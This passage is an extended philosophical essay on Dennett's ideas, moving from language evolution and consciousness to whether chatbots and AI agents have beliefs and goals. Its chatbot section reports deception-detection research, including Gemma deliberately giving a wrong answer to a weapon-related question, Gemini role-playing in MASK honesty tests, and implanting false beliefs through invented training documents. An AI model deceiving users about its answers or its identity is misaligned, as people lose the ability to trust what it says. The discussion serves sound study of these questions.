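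Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom replied in 1990 that language is a complex ability with many parts that work together, like echolocation in bats, and that only natural selection could explain such an ability. Stephen Jay Gould had sided with Chomsky and suggested that language began as a by-product of a large brain. Dennett answered that even if the brain first grew for other reasons, natural selection would still have had to turn the by-product into a working system.

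Dennett suspected that Chomsky was reluctant because he would rather leave the mind a mystery than accept that it was a collection of gadgets. At a debate at Tufts in 1978, Roger Schank defended his programs for understanding stories, and Chomsky conceded that the mind might turn out to be hundreds or thousands of makeshift gadgets. He thought this would be a shame, because psychology would be interesting only if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all, in which case we would do better to read novels. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, replied from the floor that Chomsky had forgotten a third possibility, that psychology could be like engineering.

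This may be a fair description of Chomsky's taste, but it doesn't show that he relied on a skyhook, since neither a mutation nor a law of physics is a mind. Chomsky also had reason to be cautious. The philosopher John Schwenkler notes in his Commonweal review of Dennett that language probably arose only once and left no fossils. We therefore can't compare several independent origins, as we can with eyes. One of Chomsky's supporters said that language could not be useful because it had led to war. Dennett held Chomsky partly responsible for such weak arguments, though he admitted that Chomsky did not believe them.

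Chomsky later offered an account of how language evolved. In *Why Only Us* (2016), he and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argued that a small change in the brain gave one of our ancestors a single new operation, which joins two items into a larger unit. It can join "the" and "cat", then join "saw" to the result, and so on without limit. They thought this operation first helped people to think and only later to communicate, and that natural selection could have spread it once it appeared.

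The disagreement therefore depends on how much of language is inborn. If children are born with a large set of rules that are useless without one another, a single mutation is about as unlikely to supply them all as an organism in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is to be born with all twenty connections. Pinker and Bloom would then be right that selection must have built the system gradually. If children are born with only one operation, a single mutation is plausible, but most of the intricacy of languages must then come from somewhere else.

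In his 2017 book, Dennett suggested that our ancestors could imitate sounds before they had language, and that certain sounds spread among them as habits that nobody understood. Some of these proved useful, perhaps in hunting. Sounds that were easy to tell apart, pronounce and remember would have lasted longer, which favours building many words from a few parts. On this view, words and brains adapted to each other. Children may learn their language quickly partly because forms that children found hard to learn died out. *Mental Evolution* calls this a sketch of how language could have begun, and nobody has yet shown that it began this way.

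### What experience is like

In 1974, Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Scientists can study a bat's brain and predict where it will fly. Nagel argued that this doesn't tell us how the echoes seem to the bat, because science describes what any observer could check, whereas an experience exists from one creature's point of view. David Chalmers made a related distinction in 1995. He said it is comparatively easy to explain how a brain tells colours apart, reports on its own states or moves a hand, even if the work takes a century. The *hard problem* is to explain why any experience accompanies these activities.

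If a woman burns her hand, we can predict that she will pull it away, swear and look for cold water. Suppose scientists also find the mechanism behind each of these actions and its complete evolutionary history. Dennett would say that these findings explain her pain, but Nagel and Chalmers would say that they still don't explain why the burn hurts.

Chalmers supported this with the idea of a *zombie*, a creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experience. He argued that we can conceive of one without contradiction, so the physical facts alone don't guarantee that anyone is conscious. He didn't think that zombies actually exist. Dennett asked whether zombies could tell that they were zombies. A zombie with a burnt hand would insist that it hurt, and would be baffled if we doubted it. Schwenkler finds it hard to say how we are then supposed to differ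 from zombies, although he thinks consciousness may still resist Dennett's kind of explanation.

Nagel had an answer to part of this, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Language Log's *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism*. He agreed that we would believe anything that behaved and functioned like a grown human being was conscious. But he said this belief would be "a conclusion from the evidence", and so a belief in something more than the evidence itself. He is right that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. His answer helps less with the zombie's view of itself, since the zombie claims to know from the inside exactly what Nagel claims to know.

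Dennett compared consciousness with stage magic. When a conjuror appears to saw a woman in half and put her back together, we have to explain why the audience believed he had cut her in two, not how she survived. Dennett thought that consciousness is real in the way that conjuring is real, but that the extra ingredient in the hard problem is as illusory as the sawing.

He also liked the story of Ralph Hull, an American magician with a card trick called the Tuned Deck. Hull asked a spectator to pick a card and return it to the pack, then pretended to find it by listening to the vibrations of the cards. Other magicians watched him repeatedly and never worked out how he did it. He used several methods they already knew, and whenever they tested for one he switched to another. The name had led them to look for a single new trick. Dennett suspected that the phrase "the hard problem" misleads philosophers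 in the same way, and that once scientists have explained all the easy problems, nothing will be left to explain.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a spectator fooled by a conjuror still has the experience of seeming to see a woman cut in half. John Searle therefore argued that in consciousness the appearance *is* the reality, so if it seems to me that I am in pain, then I am. Dennett thought that seeming consists in judging that something is so and being disposed to act and speak accordingly, and that it requires no inner show. A letter to The New York Review of Books quotes Nagel's summary of this view, that experience "is just a belief, manifested in what I am inclined to say". Nagel found this impossible to accept, and the letter's writer guessed that 99.9 per cent of humanity would agree with him. According to Prospect, critics renamed Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*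 (1991) "Consciousness Explained Away".

Dennett had evidence that we are poor judges of our own experience. Most people believe that they see the whole scene in front of them in colour and detail. In one of his demonstrations, a person looks straight ahead while someone else slowly brings a playing card into view from one side. The person sees the card moving well before they can tell whether it is red or black, and can name it only when it is nearly in front of them. So we can be badly wrong about how much we experience, but it is a much larger step to say that we are wrong to think there is anything it is like to see the card.

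To justify that step, Dennett's side must find the processes in the brain that make people so sure they have experiences no mechanism could explain, and must show why a burn produces this conviction as well as a tendency to avoid fires. Chalmers accepts that physical processes in his brain cause him to write books about consciousness, and that his zombie twin would write the same books. He must therefore explain how his experience can justify what he writes when it seems to play no part in causing him to write it. He suggested that basic laws of nature connect physical processes with experience, but he has only sketched what those laws might be.

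In the abstract of a 2009 talk, Dennett called some participants in disputes about consciousness "mind creationists". This begs the question against Chalmers. Experience as Chalmers describes it designs nothing, since a zombie, which has no experience, would be just as well designed as a person. To call experience a skyhook, Dennett would first have to show that a mind is nothing more than what it can do, which is the point in dispute. The charge is fairer against someone who says that experience affects our behaviour and that nothing simpler could have produced experience. If pain itself makes us pull our hands away from fires, natural selection can favour creatures that feel it, and we can ask how pain evolved.

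### Purpose in nature without God

Nagel argued in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that a theory of evolution must explain why consciousness appeared, as well as why certain bodies and behaviour did. If physics leaves out experience, a history of physical changes can't explain how experience arose. Nagel, an atheist, did not want to appeal to a creator. He suggested that nature may contain laws that favour the development of life and mind, although nobody intended the result. In his 2017 review of Dennett, quoted in Mind Matters (2019), he denied that going beyond physics is "a piece of mysticism" and said that science would have to expand.

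Nagel also doubted that natural selection could explain why we should trust our reason. The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga had similarly argued that if evolution alone produced our minds, our beliefs are unlikely to be reliable, because evolution rewards useful behaviour and not truth. Anyone who accepts this, he said, has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including their belief in evolution.

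Dennett replied that animals do better when their senses are mostly accurate, and that we can check this accuracy independently, for example by measuring how well an eagle sees. Stich's animal that avoids too many foods shows that selection can favour false beliefs in particular cases, so this reply covers only part of what we believe. Dennett relied on culture for the rest. We draw straight lines with a straightedge, which somebody made with the help of an earlier one. The first straightedges were crude, but people learned to detect their faults and make better ones, until engineers could measure deviations visible only when magnified a million times. Scientists have corrected many errors in human judgement in the same gradual way.

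Nagel could object that Dennett has assumed what he set out to defend, since we use reason to decide whether the corrections are improvements. This is true, but any defense of reason has to use reason, including one that appeals to Nagel's laws. Dennett at least gives an account of how unreliable creatures could have become more reliable.

Dennett's and Nagel's views of purpose are harder to compare. Dennett accepted purposes in nature only where natural selection could account for them, but Nagel's laws would have to work before natural selection had anything to select. These laws are not strictly a skyhook, because they involve no mind, but they would favour the kind of result a mind might have aimed at. If chemists worked out how often life should arise by chance, astronomers could test such laws by checking whether it arises far more often. Nagel did not say how much more often we should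 expect it under his laws.

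## Chatbots and whether they believe what they say

Dennett thought that people owe much of their understanding to words, which they take ready-made from others. A *language model* is a neural network that learns almost everything from people's words. Engineers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to answer as an assistant, which produces a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If a chatbot tells a traveller that the last train leaves at eleven, Dennett's idea of a crane can help explain how a machine came to produce that sentence, and the intentional stance can help us decide whether the chatbot believes it.

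### Training as a crane

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the main stage of training with the opening of *Anna Karenina*. A program gives the network the words "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The right word is "way". If the network gave it a probability of p, a common measure of the error, in bits, is

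error = −log2 p.

The error is about 6.6 bits if p is 1% and 5.6 bits if p is 2%. The program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers would reduce the error. It then changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to another passage. Engineers call this *gradient descent*. Each step is only arithmetic and requires no knowledge of families.

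Dennett used these same bits to define a real pattern. If two friends each had a copy of the network, one could send the other a passage in roughly as many bits as the network's total error on it. Better prediction therefore gives a shorter description of the text, so training favours any regularity in human writing that shortens the description.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism with nineteen of the twenty right connections did no better than one with none, until guessing gave selection a slope to climb. Training has such a slope from the start. Raising the probability of the right word from 1% to 2% counts as an improvement, even though the network would still hardly ever produce that word. Gradient descent also calculates which changes will help, whereas natural selection relies on helpful changes occurring by chance. Gradient descent seems to meet Dennett's definition of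 a crane, since it speeds up design and was invented by engineers who are themselves products of evolution.

But training doesn't start from nothing. The text already contains the results of much thinking, and a critic may say that the network only copies them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two experiments that count against this. In one, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. A separate program could then work out from the network's internal values whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that started with one of these moves out of the training data, the network played those games as well as the others, so it can't have been copying them.

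In the other experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers as on a clock, where nine plus five is two. At first it memorised its examples, so it got all of those right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it had acquired a general method that let it do new sums too. It then lost the memorised answers. Both networks were much smaller and simpler than a chatbot, so the experiments show what training can produce, but not how much of a chatbot's ability came about this way.

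Two kinds of explanation could bring a skyhook into this story. One is to say that an ability "emerged". People use the word for abilities that the trainers did not aim at, such as doing a new task after seeing a few examples. It is harmless as a description, but it explains nothing. Anyone who saw only the adding network's test scores would think that it had suddenly learned to add. Nanda and colleagues looked inside and found that the general method, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle, had been developing gradually before the scores rose. Their finding explains one small skill through simpler processes that do not themselves require intelligence. Nobody can yet do the same for most of what a chatbot does, so to call those abilities emergent is to admit that they still need such an explanation. The word would introduce a skyhook only if someone claimed that nothing simpler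 could have produced them.

The other skyhook is an extra ingredient, never described, that people are said to have and machines to lack. Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they’re talking about on A.I. consciousness* criticizes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang for denying that AI is conscious without explaining what consciousness is. Facts about ducks won't persuade someone that a duck is a dinosaur unless you also say what a dinosaur is. It is likewise fair to ask anyone who denies that chatbots have beliefs to say what a belief is. Some critics do say what is missing. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that many AI agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Such a memory is not a skyhook, because engineers can check whether a system has one and can try to build it.

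A common argument against chatbots having minds is that they are trained only to predict the next word, so they can't understand anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments of this kind and concludes that it can still be reasonable to credit language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, though we should be much more careful about consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words. For example, a network would be better at continuing a physics textbook if it had some grasp of physics. Natural selection likewise rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that can see. But this reply shows only that training could have produced beliefs, so we have to look at what chatbots do to find out whether it did.

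### Predicting a chatbot's answer

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from everyday programming. A programmer asks Gemini for help and gets instructions that don't work. She realises that Gemini "thinks" she is using a tool called virtualenv, when she is using one called poetry. She adds this to her question and expects the next answer to be right. She has attributed a false belief to the chatbot and made a testable prediction about what will happen when she corrects it.

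She couldn't have made this prediction from the physics of computer chips, and the design stance would not have helped much either. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that programmers write ordinary software to do a particular task, but train a language model until it finds its own way to do the task. Nobody wrote a program that the user could follow by hand, as she could in principle with a conventional chess computer. She may know that the network produces likely text, but to work out which text is likely, she still has to ask what a helpful expert would say after reading her correction.

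A reader who commented on that essay raised a good objection. We say that both a thermostat and a person "want" to keep a room warm, but we expect only the person to consider buying thicker curtains. When we take the intentional stance, we fill in many such expectations without noticing, so when we take it towards a chatbot, we need to know which of them still hold.

Dennett's rule for desires is the first that is hard to apply to chatbots. We can usually guess what an animal wants, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most cases, and we can then infer what it believes from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. Saying that it wants to reduce its training error is a poor answer, just as it would be to say that a mouse has maximising its descendants in mind. When both beliefs and desires are unknown,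 many combinations of the two will fit the same chatbot response.

Smith and colleagues give an example with Gemma, a smaller Google model. A user asked a multiple-choice question about how someone might have altered a virus, adding that the right answer would help him build a weapon and a wrong one would make him fail. He asked for only a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had chosen its answer to disrupt his plan. An observer who saw only the letter might conclude that Gemma had a false belief about viruses. One who also read the explanation might conclude that Gemma wanted to mislead the user, but then it is hard to see why it told him so. Smith and colleagues suggest that it was trying both to refuse and to obey the instruction to answer with a letter.

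A chatbot's beliefs also depend on what it has just read. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then answered as Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it stop without strong evidence or something close to trickery. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to be an obviously fictional character, had a different effect, so they concluded that the plain instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

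One comparison is a scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, in which Gemini is told that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach that nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini assures him that it is, but also describes its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. Models in such scenarios almost always dropped the character when the researchers told them to stop role-playing and say something about themselves. Larger and newer models also tended to judge most of the MASK instructions unlikely to come from a real user. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written the instructions, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

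In both cases Gemini said something false about itself, but the intentional stance explains them differently. When Gemini said it was Qwen, we predict its behavior best by attributing a false belief to it, and when it said it was an agent, by attributing a true belief and a role it is playing. We can tell the two cases apart only by asking further questions, and even this is not conclusive, because asking the model to stop role-playing may change what it believes.

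We often settle such doubts about people by watching what they do. If a man says that the ice will hold and then walks around the pond, we know he doesn't believe it. In an ordinary conversation, however, a chatbot can only produce more text, and when two of its statements conflict, it is not obvious which should count as its belief. Smith and colleagues expect to learn more from systems that can act, such as a program that edits files, whose actions might contradict its statements.

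A chatbot may sometimes have no belief behind what it says. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. The user asks questions, such as whether the object is alive or bigger than a mouse, then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits. The user was right to expect consistent answers but wrong to think the chatbot had one object in mind all along. A chatbot that kept private notes could write down an object before the game, and there would then be a fact about which object it had chosen.

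### How stable the beliefs are

Goldstein and Levinstein think unstable answers may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. If slightly rewording a question can reverse the answer, it is hard to see a model's answers as coming from one view of the world.

Geng, Chen, Liu and colleagues measured such changes in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). They asked models for their opinions, had them talk or read at length, and asked again. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts arguing for the opposite side. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing one software tool over another implied a belief, and the models' choices changed in line with their statements.

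A person who changed so many moral opinions in one conversation would seem to have had no firm opinions to begin with. But the result with the tools favors Dennett's view. We expect a belief, even a short-lived one, to help us predict behavior, and someone who noticed that a model's stated opinion had shifted could have predicted that its choice of tool would shift too.

Preferences can be more orderly. Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. For the largest models, the probability of finding such a cycle fell below 1%. The study is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently when asked short questions with two options. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would survive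 a long conversation, which gives a model more text that might change its answers.

Training can also change beliefs, though not always. Smith and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues (2025), who trained models on invented documents that described a false claim as true, then questioned them in various ways to see whether they believed it. Only some of the false beliefs took hold, and implausible ones were especially likely to fail. A language model, like the man who supposedly believed that rabbits are birds, seems to need more than a bare assertion to acquire an absurd belief that guides what it says in other settings.

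Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways to defend the claim that an unstable model has beliefs. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent. If you ask for a poem on Monday and play chess on Tuesday, Monday's agent wants to write a good poem and Tuesday's wants to beat you, and neither has to share the other's interests. The second is that a single agent has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

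The second defence could explain any answer, which is what Skinner disliked about folk psychology, but it can be tested. If a model aims to please, its answers should change with what each user seems to want to hear, and change much less when only the wording changes. The defence by separate agents fits Geng and colleagues' results more easily, since the models' statements and actions agreed within a conversation, but it still needs an account of what these agents are.

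### The network, the persona and the conversation

One network may be talking with many people at once. In one conversation the user may be a vegetarian, and in another the user may want a recipe for veal. If the network were a single believer, it would hold many contradictory beliefs about "the user". The believer cannot easily be a particular computer either, since a company may move a conversation from one machine to another.

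In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers compares several candidates for what we talk to when we use a chatbot. He rejects both the abstract model and the hardware that runs it. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation and its memory, and that this entity has *quasi-beliefs*. For example, it has a quasi-belief that the train leaves at eleven if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. The term leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief.

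This lets researchers study what a chatbot will say and do without first agreeing on a theory of belief. It also avoids DeVita's objection, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that we attribute too many mental states to machines if we hold that having such states is a matter of being interpretable in mental terms. But Dennett would have had no need for the prefix, because he thought that successful prediction settled whether the beliefs were real. Chalmers's term is useful mainly to people who think prediction leaves that question open.

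The computer scientist Murray Shanahan prefers to say that a chatbot plays a role. On this view, we can use ordinary words such as "believes" for the *persona*, the character the network presents, as we do for a character in a play. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" is neither lying nor mistaken. In *Talking about large language models*, Shanahan (2024) warns that talking with a chatbot can create the illusion of a thinking creature, although such systems are "fundamentally not like us". The role-play view fits the agent under the White House well. It is harder to apply to the supposed Qwen, because an actor normally knows his own name, and Gemini did not behave as if it knew it was anything other than Qwen.

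The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the character is an illusion. Each reply in a conversation may come from a different copy of the model, the first in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the one after that in Texas. Only the written record of the conversation connects them. Birch concludes that there is no lasting companion, though the user seems to meet one. Keeling and Street (2026) quote his reasons in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* and then reject them.

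Keeling and Street answer that two copies of a model are much more alike than, say, two doctors who share a patient's notes. If a second doctor had exactly the memories and habits of the first, we might well say that the first doctor's mind had continued. They admit that this doesn't cover every case, because a company may send hard questions to a large model and easy ones to a small one. They therefore argue that the persona exists in the conversation, which the user and the models keep going together, and not inside any of the models. A persona that the user scolds for being condescending may apologise ten replies later, whichever computer produces the apology. They compare this with the film *The Prestige*, in which twin brothers take turns living as one magician.

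Their argument that a persona has beliefs starts from a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and Callum plays a bard who answers every question with a rambling treatise on the meaning of life. Callum predicts Roberta's next line by asking what the queen wants, but this doesn't mean there are four minds at the table. If we attribute to Roberta a wish to keep the game going and some beliefs about the queen, we can predict everything we could by giving the queen her own mind. We can also predict what Roberta will do when someone breaks the rules and the players step out of character.

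Keeling and Street think that a chatbot has no Roberta behind it. One reason is that many copies or versions of a network may contribute to one persona. They also cite early evidence that, outside a conversation, networks trained as assistants behave much like networks trained only to predict text, and that they produce formatted data that makes no sense as an agent's actions. If there is no mind behind the persona, we can't explain the persona's beliefs as someone else's pretence.

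They also deny that the user simply imagines the persona. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face. If Chuck's brother joined him and they separately predicted Wilson's opinions, they would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball did could show either of them to be wrong. But if two users disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request, they can make the request and see. Attributing beliefs to Wilson, as to Dennett's lectern, gives no new predictions, whereas the chatbot is more like the mouse.

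This is a good answer to the claim that the persona exists only in the user's mind. But readers of a detective novel can also predict what the detective will do and check their predictions in the next chapter. Keeling and Street would presumably say that we can explain everything the detective does by the novelist's mind. So their case depends on there being no mind in the network. Oddly, this implies that if engineers built a network with a stable mind of its own that played the assistant as Roberta plays the queen, the persona would lose its beliefs even if it kept saying exactly the same things.

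In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the secret agent turned back into Gemini as soon as somebody told it to stop, which looks rather like Roberta stepping out of character. Keeling and Street could reply that the usual assistant is just another persona, which replaced the agent. To decide between these accounts, we would have to know whether the assistant's beliefs keep guiding the network while it plays the agent. Researchers might look for those beliefs in the network's internal values, but *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether anyone can identify beliefs from internal states without also looking at behaviour.

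### Granting beliefs and denying them

Philosophers call views of belief like Dennett's *interpretationism*. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that on such views some programs built around language models already have beliefs. In Smallville, a simulated town, each character has a file that records its observations, plans and goals in English, and a language model uses the file to decide what the character does next. One character, whose file gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. An observer who didn't attribute that goal to the character would see only a long list of unrelated conversations.

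Dennett warned against thinking of beliefs as sentences stored in the head, but these characters' beliefs are stored sentences. Jerry Fodor thought that belief requires such structures, so he would have less reason than usual to disagree with Dennett. The file also gives a character a memory that outlasts any one conversation, so its beliefs should be steadier than a plain chatbot's.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with the view of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. On his view, a system that behaves the right way but has no experience is a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know the aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. This seems right about how we would talk to the aliens, though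 Schwitzgebel could say we would be assuming they were conscious.

Others deny that a chatbot's sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they come from certain kinds of intention, which language models can't plausibly have. On this view, a chatbot's sentence about the last train has no more literal meaning than wave marks in the sand that happen to look like writing, though the traveller may still catch the train by relying on it.

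One reply is that a chatbot's words get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view up to a point, even for sentences that nobody has written before, but they raise a difficulty about new names. Suppose a chatbot helps someone plan a garden and calls the future pond Lake Harold. No earlier writer used that name for that pond, so the chatbot can't have borrowed its reference from one. The simplest explanation is that the chatbot itself meant the pond, which a librarian might do but a library could not. An opponent could say that the name refers to the pond only once the gardener starts using it, much as Dennett's coin detector acquired a new meaning when people in Panama found a use for it.

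Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about the sentences, chatbots might still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud from their spelling. We may doubt that he means anything by them, but he certainly has beliefs. Anyone who claims that language models have no intentions must also answer Dennett, who would attribute intentions to them wherever doing so predicted their behaviour.

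Dennett's definition gives a mixed answer for present chatbots. Within one conversation, we can predict a great many of a chatbot's answers by assuming that it believes what any well-read person would and what the user has just told it. The predictions become much less reliable when they concern what the chatbot wants or what it thinks it is, or when its instructions can be read as a script. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and expect the answer to depend on how stable models are under many different instructions. On Dennett's view, the question need not have a single answer, because he saw no exact point between the thermostat and a person at which belief begins.

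### People who see a mind in the text

People readily treat chatbots as believers, whether or not chatbots believe anything. In the 1960s, a program called ELIZA gave some users the impression that it understood them. According to Noema's *GPT’s Very Inhuman Mind*, it only rearranged what they had typed into questions. Experts can get this impression too. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* describes how hard it was, in early conversations with Google's chatbot LaMDA, to shake the idea that a "who" and not an "it" was behind the screen.

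Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and 67% attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to it. Those who used it more tended to attribute more. But the researchers had raised the subject, and people may answer such a question even if they have never thought about it before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) reports that people write to Chalmers unprompted to say that their chatbot has become a new individual, often with a name such as Aura. They say that the chatbot has beliefs and projects of its own, and they worry about its future and are often convinced that it is conscious. Such reports became common after OpenAI released a particularly flattering version of GPT-4o in early 2025. These messages show how strong the impression can be, but not how common it is, because people who don't have it don't write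 to him.

Macrine (2026) argues that the impression will persist even after people learn how chatbots work. For almost all of human history, only creatures that had to keep themselves alive could talk fluently and respond to what someone said. Our brains therefore treat fluent replies as a sign of such a creature, whatever we believe about the machine. Macrine presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. If it is right, people's reactions should depend on how human a chatbot sounds, and hardly at all on whether they think it has a mind.

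Dennett had given a similar warning in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a May 2023 essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that we naturally take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly with us, and that this is "almost impossible to resist", even for experts. Companies and governments could therefore use artificial people to hold our attention and exploit our fears. Democracy depends on citizens' informed consent, and he thought citizens who couldn't tell whom they were dealing with would lose control of what they believed.

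He compared these artificial people to counterfeit money, which threatens the trust an economy depends on. Societies punish people who forge banknotes or knowingly pass on forged ones, and Dennett wanted equally strict laws against making or passing on counterfeit people, with very severe penalties. He also wanted technology companies to put a hidden mark in whatever their systems produced, like the pattern that lets many copying machines detect banknotes and block copying.

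This is consistent with Dennett's view that anything we can reliably predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. A chatbot that passes this test could have real beliefs and still be a counterfeit person, because Dennett had argued in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) that being a person takes more than having beliefs and desires. A person must also be able to take the intentional stance towards others, communicate in language and be conscious of himself in a special way.

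The comparison with money is a weaker guide to enforcement. Few companies make colour copiers, and a forger can't easily remove the pattern from a banknote without spoiling it. But anybody can retype a chatbot's sentences to remove many kinds of hidden mark. People can also run freely available models on their own computers, where no company checks what they do. A ban would stop honest firms more easily than swindlers. It might also cover too much, because a chatbot openly identified as one doesn't pass for a person, just as toy money doesn't pass for real money.

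Lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure over a ban. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that talk directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty. It also requires machine-detectable marks on artificial text, images, sound and video, which is close to Dennett's proposal.

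Some American states have special rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and suggest a break.

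These rules deal with users who don't know they are talking to a machine, but the people who write to Chalmers about Aura already know. If Macrine is right, a reminder every three hours will change what they say about the chatbot more than how they treat it, and changing how the chatbot talks would help more. An experiment could compare users who receive the reminders with users whose chatbot sounds less like a person, to see which group confides in the chatbot less.

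## AI agents and whether they have goals

AI agents can run programs, edit files and use websites, so we have their actions to go by as well as their words. When an agent keeps working at something nobody asked it to do, people naturally say it wants something. They may be right, or the agent may only be repeating a habit from training. Dennett thought we may attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps us predict what it does, and several groups of researchers have tried to turn this criterion into a calculation.

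### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) described how a computer could work out whether a system it observes has a goal. The computer compares two ways of predicting the system's behaviour. A *device* description is a rule for how the system reacts to its immediate situation. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best next step towards it.

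Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so the device description is better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the current position, but fully describing how it reacts would take an enormous list of numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

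The researchers tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world responds only to its own last move and to what is directly in front of it, which can be one of six things. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or more than 10^14, possible rules. An agent has one of four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon, and sometimes makes mistakes. The computer starts by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely. It then gives each a penalty,

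penalty = −ln P,

where P is the probability that the description gave to the moves the triangle actually made. A difference of one point changes the odds between the descriptions by a factor of about 2.7. Orseau and colleagues tried six paths:

| Path of the triangle | Device penalty | Agent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
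| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon makes the agent description more than 900 times as likely as the device description. The clumsy path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because a system that reacted only to the nearest cell would hardly ever reach the balloon. A system can therefore have a goal even if it pursues it badly, as Dennett said of poor chess players.

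The fifth path raises Skinner's old suspicion, since anyone can explain any path by supposing that the triangle's goal keeps changing. Orseau and colleagues dealt with this by making changes of goal improbable. The chance of a change at step t is 1/(t+1), so an explanation that needs many changes gets a large penalty. If the goal can't change, the agent description of this path scores 92.1, and the device description scores better.

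The last path shows a weakness of the method. The computer classified the randomly moving triangle as a device, with 92% confidence. But giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have produced a penalty of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than the penalty for either description. The computer compared only those two descriptions, so it chose the better one even though both were poor. The result for the wall-follower also depends on the list of goals, which did not include avoiding walls.

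In theory, one could turn any agent description into a device description by adding a program that works out the best steps towards the goal. The program's length is fixed, so it would matter less and less as the record of behaviour grew. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest that the comparison might also count computing time. The verdict would then depend partly on the observer, since Nozick's Martians, who could follow every particle on Wall Street, would not need to save computing time. Orseau and colleagues accept this, whereas Dennett wanted the success of the stance to be an objective fact.

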